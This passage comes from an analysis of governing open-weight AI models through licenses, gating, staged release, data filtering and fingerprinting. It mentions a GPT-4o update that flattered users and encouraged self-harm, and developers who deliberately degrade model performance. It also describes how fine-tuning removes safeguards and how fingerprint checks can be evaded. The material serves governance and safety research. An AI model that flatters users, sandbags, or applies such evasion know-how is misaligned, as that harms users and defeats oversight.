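| A recipe assistant made from Gemma 3 is posted as Apache 2.0, without Google's terms | Changed | No | No |
| A man uses a correctly labeled OpenRAIL image model to harass a colleague | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster uses a correctly labeled Apache model to write scam letters | Kept | Yes, but they restrict no uses | Yes |

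Comparing labels would flag the first two cases and pass the last two. Only the second case breaks a flow-down clause, and it harms nobody. The third breaks a behavioral-use clause, and the fourth breaks no license term.

Losing the notice matters most when the next user would have obeyed it, unlike a harasser, who would probably have ignored it. The July follow-up describes ai-gradio, an application that can run a model whose license prohibits commercial use. The application has no recognizable license, and nothing in it indicates the model's restriction. A company that built on it could break the term without knowing, even if it would otherwise have paid for permission or chosen another model.

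### Models advertised without safeguards

Some derivatives are openly advertised as having had their safeguards removed, which is more direct evidence of conduct than a license label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which had flagged 16.5 percent of them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories a year later. Of these, 3,471 held original models, 8,164 held compressed copies, and the rest held merged models or datasets. The 2026 paper also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate such models, recommend them, or use them by default.

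The two studies searched in different ways, so the small difference between their totals is weak evidence about growth. The later one also counts repositories, many of which contain the same model in another format.

These counts do not show how many licenses were breached. Removing the safeguards from a Llama 4 model breaks Meta's acceptable use policy even if the derivative is labeled correctly, while the Apache license allows the same change to models it covers. In the earlier count, 2,820 of the models used the Llama architecture, more than any other, but this does not show how many were subject to the same Meta terms, because other developers also use the architecture and Meta's terms have varied between versions.

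The counts also do not measure harm. The earlier study found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but one person can download a model many times, and a download count does not show why people download it. Some may want a model that will write violent fiction or answer blunt medical questions, and others may want help with a crime.

### Why the terms get lost

Missing tools are one likely reason license terms get lost. Companies use programs that read the list of packages their software depends on and warn about conflicting licenses. These programs overlook models because a model usually appears only as a name in a line of code. Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that follows a license from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Copyleft software has had license-checking tools for decades.

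A prototype license recommender in the 2025 audit found at least one compatible license for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications, which suggests that most developers could comply without switching models. For an ML license, developers might only need to include a copy of the model's terms.

Developers may also misunderstand their obligations. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that some do not realize that using a model brings any, or assume that their own license overrides the model's. The uncertainty over what counts as distribution makes such mistakes easy. Model cards often don't help. Chae and colleagues found that how much information a card contained about safety and governance depended on who had developed the model and had almost no relation to the model's popularity.

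Habit probably matters as well. On GitHub, programmers usually put a license file in a project's main folder, and most choose a permissive license. On Hugging Face, people select a license in a field of the model card. In the February audit, the license information was in the card for 97 percent of the models and datasets and in a separate license file for 3 percent. A developer whose code refers to a model by name therefore usually has no license file to copy into the project.

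Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg suggest that the pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some fine-tuners may well prefer an Apache label because it attracts users, and they have little reason to expect a lawsuit. But the same pattern would appear if people accepted a familiar default, and the audits did not collect developers' reasons for choosing a license. The loss of permissive notices suggests that application developers, at least, overlook license terms more than they defy them.

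If developers drop license terms mainly by mistake, Hugging Face and GitHub could make this less common by displaying the licenses of the models a project uses and warning about conflicts, as Jewitt and colleagues recommend. This would help most with commercial terms, because companies have reason to respect those restrictions once they know about them.

### How to measure compliance in use

Ostrom could estimate the rate of water theft in Castellón because she had a record of thefts and a rough count of the opportunities to steal. The license audits provide neither figure for the misuse of open models, and better license scanners would not either, because misuse does not appear in a project's files.

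A study of whether users receive notice of license terms could start with a random sample of models and products made from weights under behavioral-use licenses, including commercial services as well as public code. For each one, researchers would establish whether its maker distributes the model, offers it online or only names it. Two lawyers could then independently decide what the license requires and check everything a user receives. Researchers could use the results to calculate how often makers breach flow-down clauses, and interview the makers to learn whether they didn't know about the clauses or chose not to comply.

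Researchers could check compliance with commercial terms separately, by finding companies whose products use a model that requires a paid license and asking the licensor which of them have one. The companies would have to be identifiable and the licensor willing to share its records, but nobody would need to read users' messages.

How people use a model is harder to observe. An inference host, which runs open weights on its own machines and sells access, could have reviewers check a random sample of requests against the license's list of forbidden uses, with suitable privacy protections. The host could then calculate a rate of apparent violations, though reviewers would often have to guess at a user's intent. A request for a fake invoice could come from a fraudster or from someone training staff to spot fraud.

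To test whether the license itself changes behavior, the host could show the forbidden uses prominently to a random half of its new customers. If one customer in 1,000 would otherwise misuse the model and the notice prevents a quarter of that misuse, detecting the difference with the usual 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level would take about 220,000 customers in each group. Only a large host could run the experiment.

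Such an experiment would miss people who run the weights on their own computers, and these may include the users most determined to break the rules. Researchers could survey them anonymously, using methods that conceal each person's answer but still allow an estimate for the group. Researchers could also start from reported cases of fraud or harassment and try to trace the model involved. That would give a count of known harms but not a rate, because the number of people using the model privately would still be unknown.

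## Rules on who gets the weights and what the weights contain

Ostrom's first principle calls for clear limits on who may use a resource and on the resource itself. A developer can limit who uses its weights by controlling downloads, and can limit the resource by withholding some models or changing what a model learns in training. These limits also constrain people who ignore a license, because they cannot misuse a model they do not have or get from a model what it never learned.

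### From account to download record

Gating means requiring identification, agreement to terms or approval before a download. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how gating works on that site, where it is off unless the developer turns it on.

| Step | What happens | What the licensor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user logs in. Access goes to individuals, never to a whole company. | A username to block |
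| Identity | The user shares an email address and, if the developer asks, an employer, country or intended use. | Someone to contact, and a false statement to point to if the answers were untrue |
| Acceptance | The user clicks to agree to the terms. | Evidence of a contract |
| Approval | The site lets the user in automatically, or the developer decides. | With manual approval, a chance to refuse |
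| Record | The developer can download a list of names, email addresses, dates and decisions. | People to question after a leak |

Approval is automatic by default, so most people who fill in the form get the files immediately. Manual approval lets developers screen requests. Meta at first handled requests for Llama 2 on its own website. Some developers have required payment for approval.

A developer can withdraw a user's access at any time without notice. The user can then no longer download files from the page, including later versions, but keeps those already downloaded. The developer's list of access requests shows who asked and what the developer decided, but nothing after that. If an unauthorized copy appears, a developer that approved 50 people can ask each of them about it, but the list is little help to one that approved half a million.

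Automatic gating is therefore useful mainly for forming contracts. Users must click to accept the terms, and US courts generally enforce such agreements. This matters to a company planning to sell a product, but makes little difference to a fraudster with a throwaway email account.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta set much stricter rules for access in February 2023 with LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. It released LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a license for noncommercial research. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

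BitTorrent has no central copy to delete, so the takedown notices Meta sent to some websites could not undo the leak. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller versions of the model on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak and the risk of misuse. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its license, including most businesses. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its models.

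A leak becomes more likely as the approved group grows. If each approved person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 10 percent for 100 people, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000.

A fence that keeps nine out of ten trespassers off a pasture saves most of the grass, but one person who gets a model's weights can copy them for the other nine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the same is true of altered models. Removing a model's safeguards may take a skilled team, but that team can publish the result for people without those skills to download and run.

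### Excluding whole countries

Some licenses exclude people by location. In 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its video generator H3 under a license that excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which together have roughly 900 million people. In a discussion on the model's page titled *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, Shinku asked how that could work when Hugging Face is in the United States.

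MiniMax's *Q&A About License* says the company excluded the United States because it is in litigation with major Hollywood studios over the copyright implications of generated video. For the other three excluded territories, it cites rules on AI video that are still changing. MiniMax says it preferred to release the model with limits, which it hopes to lift, rather than wait for the law to settle everywhere. It sells access to H3 over the internet worldwide because it can enforce safeguards on its own machines.

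Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free," 2026) contrasts H3 with other recent Chinese licenses that limit use by large businesses. The clearest effect of the H3 exclusion is to reduce MiniMax's own legal exposure. It is not a way of charging for the model, and it does little to protect the public, since someone in a permitted country can make a fake video of a person in London and post it where Londoners will see it.

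People in the excluded territories can apply for a license by committing to compliance controls. The Q&A describes a review of each applicant's plans, but Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, told one user that applicants would get access automatically. Another user noted that the form required a company name, which a hobbyist does not have. A third wrote that nothing stopped people in those countries from downloading the model and that only companies would comply.

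According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, Meta decided in 2024 to keep future models that handle more than text out of the European Union to avoid penalties under privacy law. Its text-only Llama 3.1 remained available there, but Meta later excluded the EU from Llama 4. For gated models, Hugging Face has a setting that blocks EU users by their internet address, but users can get around it with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

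### When a leaky boundary helps

Even if only companies comply, as the user predicted, the licensor benefits. A company that builds a product on H3 in Germany has contracts, as well as customers and perhaps investors who will ask about its licenses. A boundary that such companies respect can protect most of a licensor's revenue, even if thousands of hobbyists cross it.

Universities behaved similarly after the LLaMA leak, even though the leaked files were easy to find online. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users needed Meta's originals to reconstruct the model. Other researchers trained a substitute called OpenLLaMA from scratch and released it under Apache 2.0.

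Gating also gives a licensor some power over users, because those who lose access keep their copy but stop getting updates. This is a serious problem for a business that needs each improvement and repair, but less of a problem for a fraudster, because a model that can write a convincing scam letter today will still be able to in two years.

Most people can't run the largest models at home because the models are too big. At one byte per parameter, the smallest LLaMA takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 takes up about 2,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from changing the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If such a model leaks, fewer people can use it, and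 a larger share of those who can are organizations with something to lose.

That protection will weaken as chips improve and people compress the model. It also does not stop anyone who can pay a company to run the model for them.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit what they publish and when. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show why timing matters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

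Staged release is meant to reveal such problems while the developer can still act on them. Selected testers first use the model under controlled conditions, then a larger group gets access, and finally the developer releases the weights.

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws in software, for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab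 had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week limit on access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

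The delay probably helped most by giving defenders a head start. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Whether two weeks was enough depends on how many of these the maintainers, many of them volunteers, fixed in that time. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of structured access, but Z.ai developed that framework jointly with Concordia AI, so this is partly a company's assessment of itself.

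The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers should publish green-zone models, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for open weights than for a model offered through a company's own service, where safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk.

A rule like this would do more than a license to prevent the worst misuse, provided developers apply it even when doing so is against their interests. They usually run the decisive tests on their own models, and a company whose rivals are about to publish has reason to rate its model yellow rather than red. Withholding a model also achieves little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues accept this argument but warn that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can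 add up to a large increase in risk.

CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users. Those weights would then leak, as LLaMA's did, unless the group stayed small.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* supports staged release and describes research into whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If they could, it would matter less who had the weights. The Centre for Future Generations also urges developers to look beyond access controls to what models can do, although it considers the available methods to be at an early stage.

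Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to "unlearn" a subject. This tends to leave the knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it back. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, have repeatedly undone leading methods. Researchers who propose a new defense often report that it withstands thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test these defenses, the best last several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes some of the confusion to studies using different attacks and measures of success.

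Filtering the training data works better for some subjects, because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the strongest test of this, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This version's filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

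The team tested the models with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects. When the team then trained the filtered models on the missing material, they still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times as much training as the earlier methods could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid the older protection but did not affect the filtered models.

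Even ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They argue that suitable training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the research collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create. This is plausible, but the obstacle would shrink if somebody published such a collection, just as restricting access to weights fails once someone leaks them.

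Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model could have reached the same level in medicine with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

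The factor of 7,000 measures how slowly the filtered model learned medicine, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine after release. Rathi and Radford found their models about ten times as robust to such teaching as models treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model was less than a thousandth the size of the largest Qwen3.8.

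Other results are less favorable to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding an older type of defense helped, but none of the defenses worked when testers both trained the models further and supplied text. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss it had trained for misuse still did not reach its threshold for high capability. Both findings can be true, because a model may fall short of a threshold for reasons unrelated to the filter.

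*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the tenfold advantage of filtering and the limit of several hundred steps for unlearning from earlier research, so it does not independently confirm them. O'Brien and Casper led both the biology experiment and the review of open problems. The case for filtering therefore rests heavily on a few experiments with fairly small models, though a different team, Rathi and Radford, reached a similar conclusion on a different subject.

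Filtering also suits some harms much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Most behavioral-use clauses concern conduct that requires no rare knowledge. For example, no filter could remove a model's ability to write a fraudulent letter without ruining the model, because writing a polite letter takes the same ability. Filtering is also difficult for computer security because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

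In the villages that Cox and colleagues reviewed, clear boundaries around users had a better record than clear boundaries around the resource. For model weights, limiting what the weights contain looks more promising against a narrow set of severe harms, because knowledge filtered out of a model is also missing from leaked copies. Limits on users are still better for enforcing commercial terms, which mostly apply to companies that can be found.

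### The cost to legitimate users, and the club objection

Any gated release will sometimes refuse people who have good reasons to want access. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of an image model wanted for academic robotics research. The institute has been on a US export blacklist since 2020, which may or may not explain the refusal. *Hugging Face Gated Community* is a first-person account of being refused a small Llama model without knowing why. Hugging Face lets developers give a reason for a rejection but does not require one, and a rejected user cannot apply again unless the developer reopens the request.

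Restrictions can hurt defenders too. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models prevented it from using them for the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai.

When a developer filters the training data, anyone can still have the model, but a vaccine researcher gets the same weakened version as a terrorist. O'Brien and colleagues' filters also removed many harmless documents along with the worrying ones. The developer could give trusted researchers a separate unfiltered model, but it would then have to control who gets access and worry about leaks again.

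Some people object that gating turns a commons into a club. By Hess and Ostrom's table, they are right, because the developer can exclude people. MiniMax's critics made a version of this objection, arguing that weights are not meaningfully open if many developers cannot legally use them.

Exclusion alone does not disqualify a gated model from being a commons, because the villages Ostrom studied also kept outsiders off their pastures. A more important difference is who controls membership. The villagers of Törbel adopted their own articles and knew what gave a household its rights. A person who wants a gated model must apply to a company, which can refuse without explanation and change its mind without notice, and even accepted users have no say in its decisions.

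A developer could answer much of this objection by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the company hear appeals, as committees that control access to genomic data can do. Reviewing applications this carefully takes time, so it is practical for a few high-risk models with hundreds of applicants but not for a model that millions of people download.

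## Detecting which model is running and what it is used for

A licensor has to establish that someone is running its model, and using it in a way the license forbids, before acting against them. Researchers have made good progress on identifying models. Determining what people use them for is much harder, and identifying the model does little to help. License labels don't establish either fact, because they record only what the uploader declared.

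### Four ways to identify a model

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait showing that a model descends from particular weights. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and developers plant others. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a program can detect in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Preparation before release | How a user can weaken it |
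|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights or internal activity | The suspect model's files | None | Rearranging or retraining parts of the model |
| Comparing answers | Permission to ask the suspect model questions | None | Recognizing the test questions and changing the answers |
| Planted markers | Permission to ask questions | Training the model on secret questions and answers | Further training |
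| Watermarked output | Text that the model wrote | Building the watermark into the weights | Further training or merging |

Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence that two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A neural network contains many units that a developer can list in any order without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers work separately, unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units come in the same order. If they do, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

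The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It worked even on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as the original was trained on. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that lines the units up first. The second test doesn't give an exact probability, but it still distinguished related from unrelated models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. Both tests classify a model as independent if its developer started from new random weights and trained it on another model's outputs. The Stable Diffusion license counts some models of that kind as derivatives,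 so a licensor with a valid complaint could still get a negative result.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same 200 prompts and measured how much each layer changed a model's internal state. They correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Three earlier methods, which compared the internal states directly, also caught every related pair but wrongly flagged between 71 and 100 percent of the unrelated ones.

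Part of the problem was the usual measure of similarity, which scored two sets of random noise at 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the measure did not solve the problem, because models trained separately on similar text do learn to represent it in similar ways. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older methods, since Tang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for all of them and a stricter one would have produced fewer false alarms.

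### A mistaken match

On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, who runs Sionic AI, accused Upstage, a fellow Korean company, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale numbers as they pass through the network, were 96.8 percent similar. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive responded the next day by showing about 70 people from industry and government the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

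Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* traces the original analysis's error to its use of cosine similarity, which is high whenever two lists of numbers share a large average. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) run in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is about 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first brings it to −1. LayerNorm parameters start at 1 and usually stay positive, so nearly any two models will look alike by the original measure.

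After this correction, the similarity between Solar and GLM was about 0.01. Microsoft's Phi, which is unrelated to either, scored about 0.99 against both before the correction and 0.02 after it. INTELLECT-3, which its developer made from GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 both times. If Ko had included an unrelated model in the first analysis, the mistake would probably have been obvious. Sionic AI also noted that the LayerNorm parameters it examined were only about 190,000 of the model's 100 billion, too few to establish whether Solar was derived from GLM.

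The dispute ended within days, partly because anyone could download the weights and Upstage had kept its records. A developer without training logs would have had more trouble clearing its name.

### Asking the suspect model questions

When a company only sells access to a model over the internet, outsiders can examine only the model's answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, identify related models by the unusual mistakes they share. They give the original model multiple-choice questions and keep 40 to which it consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. They then ask the suspect model those questions, with the options in four different orders, and count how often it chooses the same wrong answers.

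In one illustration, a related model matched the original on 39 of 40 questions and an unrelated one on 10. Across 770 pairs, the method caught 87.8 percent of related models at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones. It caught 93.5 percent in a second test, where the models ran with different instructions and settings, as they might in a commercial product. Each check took 38 seconds.

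The best rival methods caught only 19.4 percent in the main test, but much of the gap between them and Zhang and colleagues' method came from differences in question format. When every model received questions in the same plain format, the strongest rival caught 81.6 percent and Zhang and colleagues' method caught 89.8 percent. Outsiders often cannot choose the format, so the larger gap may still be more realistic.

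*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces small typing errors into questions and compares how two models' answers change. On a separate benchmark with 149 target models, it caught 40.3 percent of related models at a 1 percent false alarm rate, more than the other tested methods that use only answers and need no training. REEF, which reads a model's internal states, caught 63.4 percent. But REEF was also one of the three methods that did badly in the comparison by Tang and colleagues, where it flagged every unrelated pair as related, so choosing the cutoff well matters a great deal.

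Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested the other team's method, but both tested an older one, ZeroPrint. It did better on the 149-model benchmark than in the main test of *Stemma*, so the higher score in *Stemma* doesn't seem to come from easier test models.

Very short answers can also help identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes asking a service many times for a random number, a random letter or a favorite number, in four languages, and comparing how often each answer comes up. Models give some "random" numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs between models.

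All of this assumes that the company running the service isn't trying to deceive the investigator. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions mainly from one public collection, so a company could train its model to answer those questions differently. They did not test this. They also warn that a false match could damage a company's reputation and that their score should not be the only basis for enforcement.

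### Planted markers and watermarks

A developer can also train a model to give preset answers to secret questions. *DNF* (2026) describes how the owner then sends the questions to a suspect model and counts how many produce the preset answer. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), between 93.0 and 99.5 percent of the planted question-answer pairs worked, depending on the model, when the researchers inserted them and before anyone had modified the model further.

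Markers could be particularly useful for small gated releases. A developer with 50 approved users could plant a different marker in each user's copy and, if one leaked, identify whose it was. It is too late to plant markers in weights that are already public.

Watermarks are the only one of the four methods that could link a fake news article to a model without access to the model. The usual kind doesn't suit open weights, because the host's software adds it as the model generates text, and someone running the model at home can use different software. Researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights instead. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), every version tested on one Llama 2 model became harder to detect during up to 2,500 steps of further training, although the new method held up best. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can also leave a watermark strong in general text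 but weak in the model's replies to users' requests.

Merging two models weakens these watermarks as well. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) notes that Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, so ordinary users could remove a watermark without intending to.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-known identification of a model in a commercial product came from inspecting the product's traffic, without any of these methods. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. VentureBeat reported that a developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program on a local computer. The traffic contained the name of the requested model, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast." Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight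 model from Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training.

Moonshot employees then reported that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matched Kimi's. This match alone would have been weaker evidence, because a developer can train a model from scratch using a published tokenizer.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. Moonshot then publicly supported Cursor, saying Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company.

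The public license for Kimi K2.5 was the MIT license with one added condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to "prominently display" the model's name in its interface. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the same condition from the earlier Kimi K2 license, which it classes as permissive. The condition concerns attribution, and nothing in the license forbids harmful use. (Moonshot has since changed its terms for newer models.) VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have been meeting the condition at first, but nobody established a breach, and the agreement through Fireworks may have replaced the public license.

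Fynn succeeded because of an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The same check would fail today. A statistical fingerprint might also have been unreliable, because Cursor used about three times as much computing for further training as had gone into the base model, though computing is only a rough guide to how much the weights changed.

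Authorities can also ask a company directly which models it uses. Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor told two US House committees in November, after their months-long investigation, that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

### What people do with the model

Fynn discovered which model Cursor was running, but not whether any of Cursor's customers were using it to write malware. To find that out, someone would have had to see the customers' requests and understand what they were for.

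When people run a model on their own computers, the licensor can't directly observe how they use it. The software could report what they ask the model, but they can choose a program that doesn't, or disconnect the computer from the internet. The licensor would then have to search the computer, which would normally require a court's help.

Misuse can become visible in other places, but each gives only part of the picture:

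| Where evidence appears | What it can show about the model | What it can show about the use |
|---|---|---|
| A private computer | Nothing to outsiders | Nothing to outsiders |
| An inference host | The host knows which weights it runs | Requests and answers, but often not their purpose |
| A public product | Answers to test questions | What the product is sold to do |
| Published text, images or audio | Perhaps a watermark | The content, but often not who made it |
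| A complaint | Usually nothing | The harm, after it has happened |

Even complete records may not show whether a use is forbidden, because many clauses depend on the user's purpose. Suppose a language model's license included the Stable Diffusion license's ban on generating information for asylum decisions. A student and an asylum officer could send the model the same request to summarize conditions in a particular country. Only the officer would break the license, but the text of the request wouldn't show which of them had sent it.

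Public products are easier to judge. If a company advertises an unlicensed medical chatbot, the advertisement shows what the model is used for, and the licensor only has to show that the chatbot runs on its model.

McDuff and colleagues wrote in the 2025 study that tools for tracking adherence to use clauses were "severely lacking." Code scanners can find projects that use a restricted model, but they are less able to detect how people use the model. Large companies may be able to investigate, but academics and small organizations, who made many of the licenses in the study, may not know who is using their work. McDuff and colleagues suggest starting with fingerprints and watermarks, along with a public place to report violations, modeled on the forums where programmers discuss open-source licenses. Without such tools, they expect some developers to deliberately make their models perform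 badly in sensitive areas.

Reports from the public would often miss covert surveillance or a biased hiring system, because the people affected may never learn that a model was involved.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a licensor could check a million deployments of its model, and 1 percent of them break a use condition. Its detector catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the compliant deployments.

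| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 32 percent of the flags are right (9,500 of 29,300), because compliant deployments outnumber those in breach 99 to 1. If one deployment in 1,000 were in breach, fewer than 5 percent of the flags would be right.

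At the original base rate of 1 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten flags to be correct. The fingerprint studies are too small to demonstrate a rate that low, even for the easier task of identifying a model. Tang and colleagues classified all 672 unrelated pairs correctly, but if those pairs were independent samples, that result would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.45 percent.

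If a second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would confirm 9,025 of the violations and only 396 of the false alarms, so about 96 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But two programs may well make the same mistakes, such as confusing a crime novel with the planning of a crime. People could review all 29,300 flags instead, which at half an hour each would be a year's full-time work for about eight people.

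An inaccurate detector could still deter people. The chance of flagging a guilty deployment exceeds the chance of flagging an innocent one by 0.93, so by the condition from Ostrom's herding game, a fine of 1.08 would outweigh a gain of 1 from breaking the rules. But if the licensor punished everyone it flagged, about two-thirds of them would be innocent, and people who see others wrongly punished have less reason to respect the rules. The calculation also assumes that the licensor can see every deployment, including those on private computers.

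### Who watches in a forest

Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who are users or are accountable to them. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom (2005) examined 178 groups of forest users. Groups that monitored more tended to have forests that foresters judged to be in better condition. This was true whether or not a group was formally organized, depended heavily on the forest, or had strong ties of trust among its members. People may also monitor a forest more closely because it is in good condition, so the correlation doesn't prove that monitoring improved the forests.

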